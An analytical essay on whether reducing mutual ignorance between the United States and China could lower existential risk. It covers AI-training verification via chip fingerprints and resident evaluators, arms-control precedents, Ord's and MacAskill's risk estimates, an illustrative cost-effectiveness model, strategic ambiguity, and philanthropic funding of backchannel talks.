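An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI would need much more than a hotline between governments. Most proposals for verifying such an agreement start with computer chips, because the largest models need many thousands of advanced ones and only a few companies can make them.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors might verify which AI models a developer has trained. Each chip would occasionally store a kind of fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that each fingerprint matched a declared run. They would then repeat small parts of the run to check that the record was genuine.

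The arithmetic is like that of the missile inspections. If a country used 1% of its chips for a secret training run, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But this works only if the inspectors know about all the country's chips, including any that were smuggled or secretly made. A small secret run is also more worrying than a few extra warheads, because a new method might make the resulting model much more powerful than the size of the run suggests.

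Training records also contain the code, data and models that companies most want to protect. An inspector who could copy them might help a rival catch up, which is again the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. One possible solution is to check the records on a sealed computer that reports only whether the developer has followed the rules. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the computer, which is difficult when they suspect each other's chips and software.

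*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes several separate verification methods, so that a failure in one doesn't ruin the whole system. Some use security features inside AI chips, some use monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think such a system could eventually work, but say many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested.

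| What a government wants to know | What is possible now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the largest data centres are** | Satellite images and electricity records | A reliable way to find small or disguised sites |
| **Which country a chip is in** | Sales records, and optional software from the chip maker Nvidia | A method that works when the chip's owner is trying to deceive |
| **What the chips have been doing** | Companies' own records and small-scale research demonstrations | Proof, for the largest training runs, that a hostile government would believe without seeing the secrets |
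| **What a finished model can do** | Tests on the public version, or on a fuller version if the company allows it | A way to tell whether the company has shown its best model |

A limited agreement might not need everything in the last column. Two governments could promise to declare every data centre above a certain size and check each other's declarations by satellite. Each would learn little about the other's models but would know roughly how much computing power the other had, and a large undeclared site would be a warning.

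### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside experts already test some models before release, usually for a limited time and with whatever access the company gives them. Some people want to place evaluators inside the laboratories, where they could follow training as it happens, test unreleased models and talk to staff. They could report a dangerous change before the public or a competitor saw any product. Early reporting matters because, as Fudenberg and Koh found, restraint can break down if firms can hide their progress for too long.

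Arms control offers a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They watched the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They had no right to move freely inside the factory, because they only needed to know what left it.

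AI laboratories have no such gate. A model is a file that can be copied instantly, and engineers can use a dangerous model inside the company without releasing it. Evaluators would therefore need access to the work itself, including the company's most valuable secrets. They could leak those secrets, or come to depend on the company and grow reluctant to criticise it. The US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to a different plant every few years to protect their independence.

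An American evaluator might reassure the American public but not Beijing, which would suspect it of helping to cover up a government project. Beijing would trust Chinese evaluators more, but no American company is likely to let them in, and Chinese companies would be just as wary of American evaluators. A compromise might be to let foreign evaluators ask a few fixed questions, such as whether a model had passed an agreed safety test before anyone used it to write code for its successor, and receive only yes-or-no answers that they could check.

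The two governments would first have to agree on the tests. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, thinks the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The governments can discuss both subjects without revealing how advanced their own unreleased models are, although some tests could be dangerous to share, such as a very detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

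## Is reducing this ignorance a good way to reduce existential risk?

Most work on existential risk deals with one danger at a time, such as a flaw in an AI system or a shortage of protective equipment for a pandemic. Hostility between great powers could make several dangers worse at once. A government that expects a war has more reason to develop new weapons, rush their testing and stop its scientists from sharing knowledge with foreign colleagues. If ignorance causes some of that hostility, reducing it could help with all these dangers, including some nobody has thought of yet.

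Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) goes further, claiming that every potentially catastrophic challenge requires international cooperation. That is too strong, since a company can fix its own AI without another country's cooperation. But those fixes don't protect anyone from a reckless foreign competitor, and hostile governments will find it harder to agree on rules for both companies.

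### How much risk runs through rivalry?

Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. In *The Precipice*, he guesses that about a tenth of this risk, or 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand, so most of the 1.7 points presumably comes from other dangers that war would worsen, such as engineered diseases and badly controlled AI.

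These are rough guesses. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers are not completely objective and are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

The philosopher William MacAskill seems to give rivalry a much larger role. Founders Pledge quotes his claim in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that "most of the risk we face" comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. He argues that countries in such conflicts may build and use weapons they otherwise wouldn't, and that they cooperate less against other threats.

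The two statements can be reconciled because they measure different things. MacAskill's is about the share of existential risk that occurs in futures with a great-power war, hot or cold, while Ord's is about how much the risk would fall without war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of possible futures include a hot or cold war between great powers, and that the chance of existential catastrophe is 12% in those futures and 6% in the rest. The total risk is then 10.2%, and 82% of it occurs in futures with such a war. But guaranteed peace would lower the total only to 6%, a 41% reduction. If these wars had no effect on the risk, 70% of it would still occur in futures that included them. Ord's kind of estimate is therefore the better guide to what peace would achieve, although his covers only hot wars and MacAskill's also includes cold ones.

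80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war in the next century will directly cause an existential catastrophe. The top of that range is 40 times the bottom, and the estimate leaves out the indirect effects that make rivalry a risk factor.

### The Founders Pledge study

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, published its great-power competition study with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Founders Pledge set out to test the claim it quotes from MacAskill. For most of the seven effects it examines, on war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technology, it expects fiercer competition to raise the risk, but it is much less sure how large the effects are.

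It also says that some effects could go either way. Competition might make the world safer in several ways. A government that fears a biological attack may pay for vaccines and sensors that would also help against a laboratory leak. Countries that distrust each other may adopt different policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. A balance of power could also stop a single government from imposing a permanent dictatorship on the world, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe.

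Founders Pledge concludes that competition between the most powerful states is probably one of the biggest drivers of existential risk. This supports only part of the case for reducing ignorance, because the study treats paranoia and secrecy as results of competition. If rivalry keeps producing secrecy, a programme that reduces ignorance may have to keep running just to prevent ignorance from rising again.

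### Sizing the claim

A rough estimate of how much such a programme could reduce existential risk is the product of four numbers, minus any risk the programme adds. The numbers are the total existential risk, the share that depends on great-power competition, the share of that due to ignorance, and the fraction of this last share that the programme could remove.

Suppose the four numbers are 10%, 30%, 20% and 10%, all of them invented. Competition then accounts for 3 percentage points of risk, of which ignorance accounts for 0.6 points. The programme removes a tenth of that, or 0.06 percentage points, before any subtraction.

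That is six chances in 10,000. If the catastrophe were human extinction, this reduction would save about five million people now alive, in expectation. But removing a tenth of the risk due to ignorance is a job for governments, and would probably take something like working inspections, reliable hotlines and checks on AI development together. A $10 million charitable programme might remove only a ten-thousandth of that risk. That would still save about 5,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each, which compares well with the best global health charities. If the programme removed only a hundred-thousandth, each life would cost $20,000, and nobody could tell from the results which figure was right.

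The next table varies one number at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are also invented, except that the highest total risk is close to Ord's estimate.

| | Value in the example | Possible range | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total existential risk** | 10% | 3–17% | 0.02–0.10 |
| **Share that depends on competition** | 30% | 10–50% | 0.02–0.10 |
| **Share of that due to ignorance** | 20% | 2–50% | 0.006–0.15 |
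| **Part the programme removes** | 10% | 1–20% | 0.006–0.12 |

The programme reduces the risk by 0.00006 percentage points if every number is at the bottom of its range, and by 0.85 percentage points, about 14,000 times as much, if every number is at the top.

The share due to ignorance is probably the least known. Ord and others have guessed at the first two numbers, and a funder can find out whether a hotline works. But the historical cases give no clear figure for this share, because the governments that misjudged their rivals' weapons usually had other reasons to build their own or to attack.

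Causes can also overlap. In a hypothetical set of ten wars, six needed both a conflict of interests and a mistake about the rival, three needed only the conflict, and one needed only the mistake. Ending the mistakes would have prevented seven wars, and ending the conflicts would have prevented nine. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, evidence that conflicting interests matter a great deal does not show that ignorance matters little.

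The programme can also increase risk overall. It can reduce only the 0.6 points due to ignorance, but its side effects could increase all the risk from competition. In the example, 2.94 points of that risk remain after the programme's reduction, and raising them by just over 2% would cancel the benefit. That could happen if inspections showed an attacker where to aim, or if two governments learned that they were almost level in a race and cut their safety work.

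Even if reducing this ignorance does more good than harm, other programmes might reduce existential risk more. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30. A programme that cut that risk by 2% would reduce existential risk by about as much as the one in the example, and might not need a rival's consent. Founders Pledge's suggestions include research on improving safety culture in government bureaucracies, which could reduce accidents even if the two sides learned nothing new about each other.

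### If the truth is bad news

Accurate information may confirm a government's worst fears. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state behind in a technology race will not use a risky technology before catching up if that state is only moderately hostile or not very capable. A leading state that learned its rival was both very hostile and highly capable would have good reason to worry.

An article from the Lowy Institute argues that the United States and China are already in a "suicide region", where both understand that artificial general intelligence is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. If so, more research on the danger would not stop them. Monitoring might, because that fear depends partly on what each believes the other is doing now. But it would help only if both governments preferred stopping together to winning.

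Whether learning the truth about a rival starts more arms races than it stops depends partly on what governments believe beforehand. In the earlier arms race example, a state did better to hold back if it saw less than a 25% chance that its rival was aggressive. A state that puts the chance at 50% would therefore build. If its estimate is right, learning the truth would let it stop in half of all cases. A state that puts the chance at 15% would hold back and, if its estimate is right, learning the truth would make it start building in 15% of cases.

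Better information tends to stop arms races between suspicious governments and start them between trusting ones. The United States and China are already suspicious of each other, which is a reason to favour better information. Even when better information leads a government to arm, the result is not always bad, because arming against a real aggressor may deter a war. Britain, for example, might have been safer if it had understood Hitler's aims sooner.

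Ruhl, who thought the American government was right to race for the atomic bomb, suggests asking when competition over AI is "suboptimal". He takes the term from Charles Glaser, who uses it for arms build-ups that were the wrong choice in the situation a state actually faced. Better information can prevent some of these build-ups, but it would have little effect on one that a well-informed government would also have chosen.

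### Doubt that deters

Some uncertainty is deliberate. For decades American governments have generally avoided saying whether they would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. It is meant to restrain both sides, because China cannot count on the United States staying out of a war, and Taiwan cannot count on American help if it provokes one by declaring independence.

When a state says clearly what it will defend, rivals can conclude that it won't defend the rest. In January 1950 Secretary of State Acheson described an American "defensive perimeter" in Asia that did not include South Korea, and in June North Korea invaded. Critics blamed the speech, but historians disagree about how much it mattered, because the communist victory in China and the first Soviet atomic test had also encouraged Stalin, who had to approve the invasion.

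Ambiguity can protect territory that a state would not fight for, but it risks a war if a rival attacks a place the state will defend. Suppose a state owns ten islands and would fight for only four of them. A rival gains 1 by taking an undefended island and loses 5 if it has to fight. If the rival knows that four are defended but not which four, attacking one at random is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 on average, so it leaves them all alone. If it learns which four, it takes the other six.

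If the rival wrongly believes that only one island in ten is defended, attacking at random looks worth 0.4, so it attacks, and there is a 40% chance of war. With full information, the owner would lose six islands but there would be no war. Ambiguity can therefore protect more territory, but it raises the risk of war if the rival guesses badly. Someone concerned mainly with existential risk might accept losing the six islands for a lower risk of nuclear war, but the islands' owner probably wouldn't. Repeated losses might also make the owner more willing to fight over the next one.

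States also gain from choosing which weapons their rivals know about, as Jensen and colleagues describe in the case of China and Russia, so they are unlikely to welcome a programme that takes that choice away.

The objection applies to some kinds of ignorance more than others. A state gains nothing from having its missile test mistaken for an attack, or an accidental cyberattack mistaken for a deliberate one. A programme could work on preventing such mistakes and leave red lines vague. But some Chinese officials have argued that even the danger of an accident has a benefit, because it makes American forces more careful.

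### What could outside money add?

Great powers already spend heavily on finding out about each other. Congress provided about $106 billion for American intelligence in the 2024 financial year, though only part of that went on watching other great powers. Current, former and likely future officials of rival powers also meet informally, which is known as backchannel diplomacy. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give a total of $1 million to $4 million a year to such talks involving the United States, which is at most about 0.004% of the American intelligence budget.

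Informal talks can give both sides the same information, whereas what spies learn reassures only their own government. A few million dollars more might therefore make a difference if spent on such talks, though it would hardly matter if governments lacked only raw information.

Spending more on secrets can even make them harder to use well. The National Intelligence University (2024) cites an estimate that unnecessary classification costs the United States $18 billion a year, with 400 million pages awaiting a decision on release. Ruhl thinks people's tendency to trust information more because it is secret, which psychologists call the secrecy heuristic, may also be a big problem. He sees some merit in the suggestion that it helps explain why intelligence analysts underperformed in forecasting tournaments.

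Private groups have sometimes obtained information that governments could not agree to share. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, made a deal with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. American scientists were soon recording there, when many in Washington doubted that Moscow would ever allow it. The project made it harder to argue that a test ban could not be verified. But better information did not quickly change American policy, and the United States kept testing until 1992.

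The $1 million to $4 million figure covers only backchannel talks, and other related work gets more. In September 2023 Founders Pledge gave the Pacific Forum $200,000 for talks between Americans and Chinese on nuclear strategy, and in January 2024 it gave the Carnegie Endowment about $2.5 million for a project called "Averting Armageddon". It also helped arrange a $300,000 grant for work at Carnegie on the dangers of AI competition between the two countries, including unofficial talks. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists Founders Pledge among the backers of RAND's research on the geopolitics of AGI, along with Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

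Founders Pledge calls backchannel talks among the most underfunded areas in its field. It is one of the largest funders of these talks, so it should know their budgets well, but it also raises money for this work. 80,000 Hours considers war much less neglected than some of its other top problems, because thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on it. These views are compatible. Founders Pledge acknowledges that many institutions study national competitiveness, but finds that few study how it affects extreme risks. 80,000 Hours likewise sees a shortage of experts who understand both international politics and advanced AI.

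A small budget doesn't show that more money would do much good. Talks are useful only if the participants can influence their governments, and there may not be many such people on either side. 80,000 Hours thinks reducing the risk of great-power war is very difficult. Founders Pledge calls tractability its biggest concern, since states have strong incentives to compete and people inside them have incentives to encourage competition. But its earlier *Great power conflict report* expects that philanthropists can "nudge humanity towards a peaceful outcome", because it considers anything from all-out war to renewed cooperation still possible.

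Better threat assessment, another of Founders Pledge's suggestions, avoids some of these difficulties because it needs no agreement with the rival and gives away no secrets. A foundation could pay outside analysts to forecast a rival's missile deployments or AI spending, publish the forecasts and later score them against what happened. The scores would show whether the analysts were improving. It would be much harder to show that a government had built fewer weapons as a result, especially if the more accurate forecasts threatened the budget of an agency that preferred the old ones.
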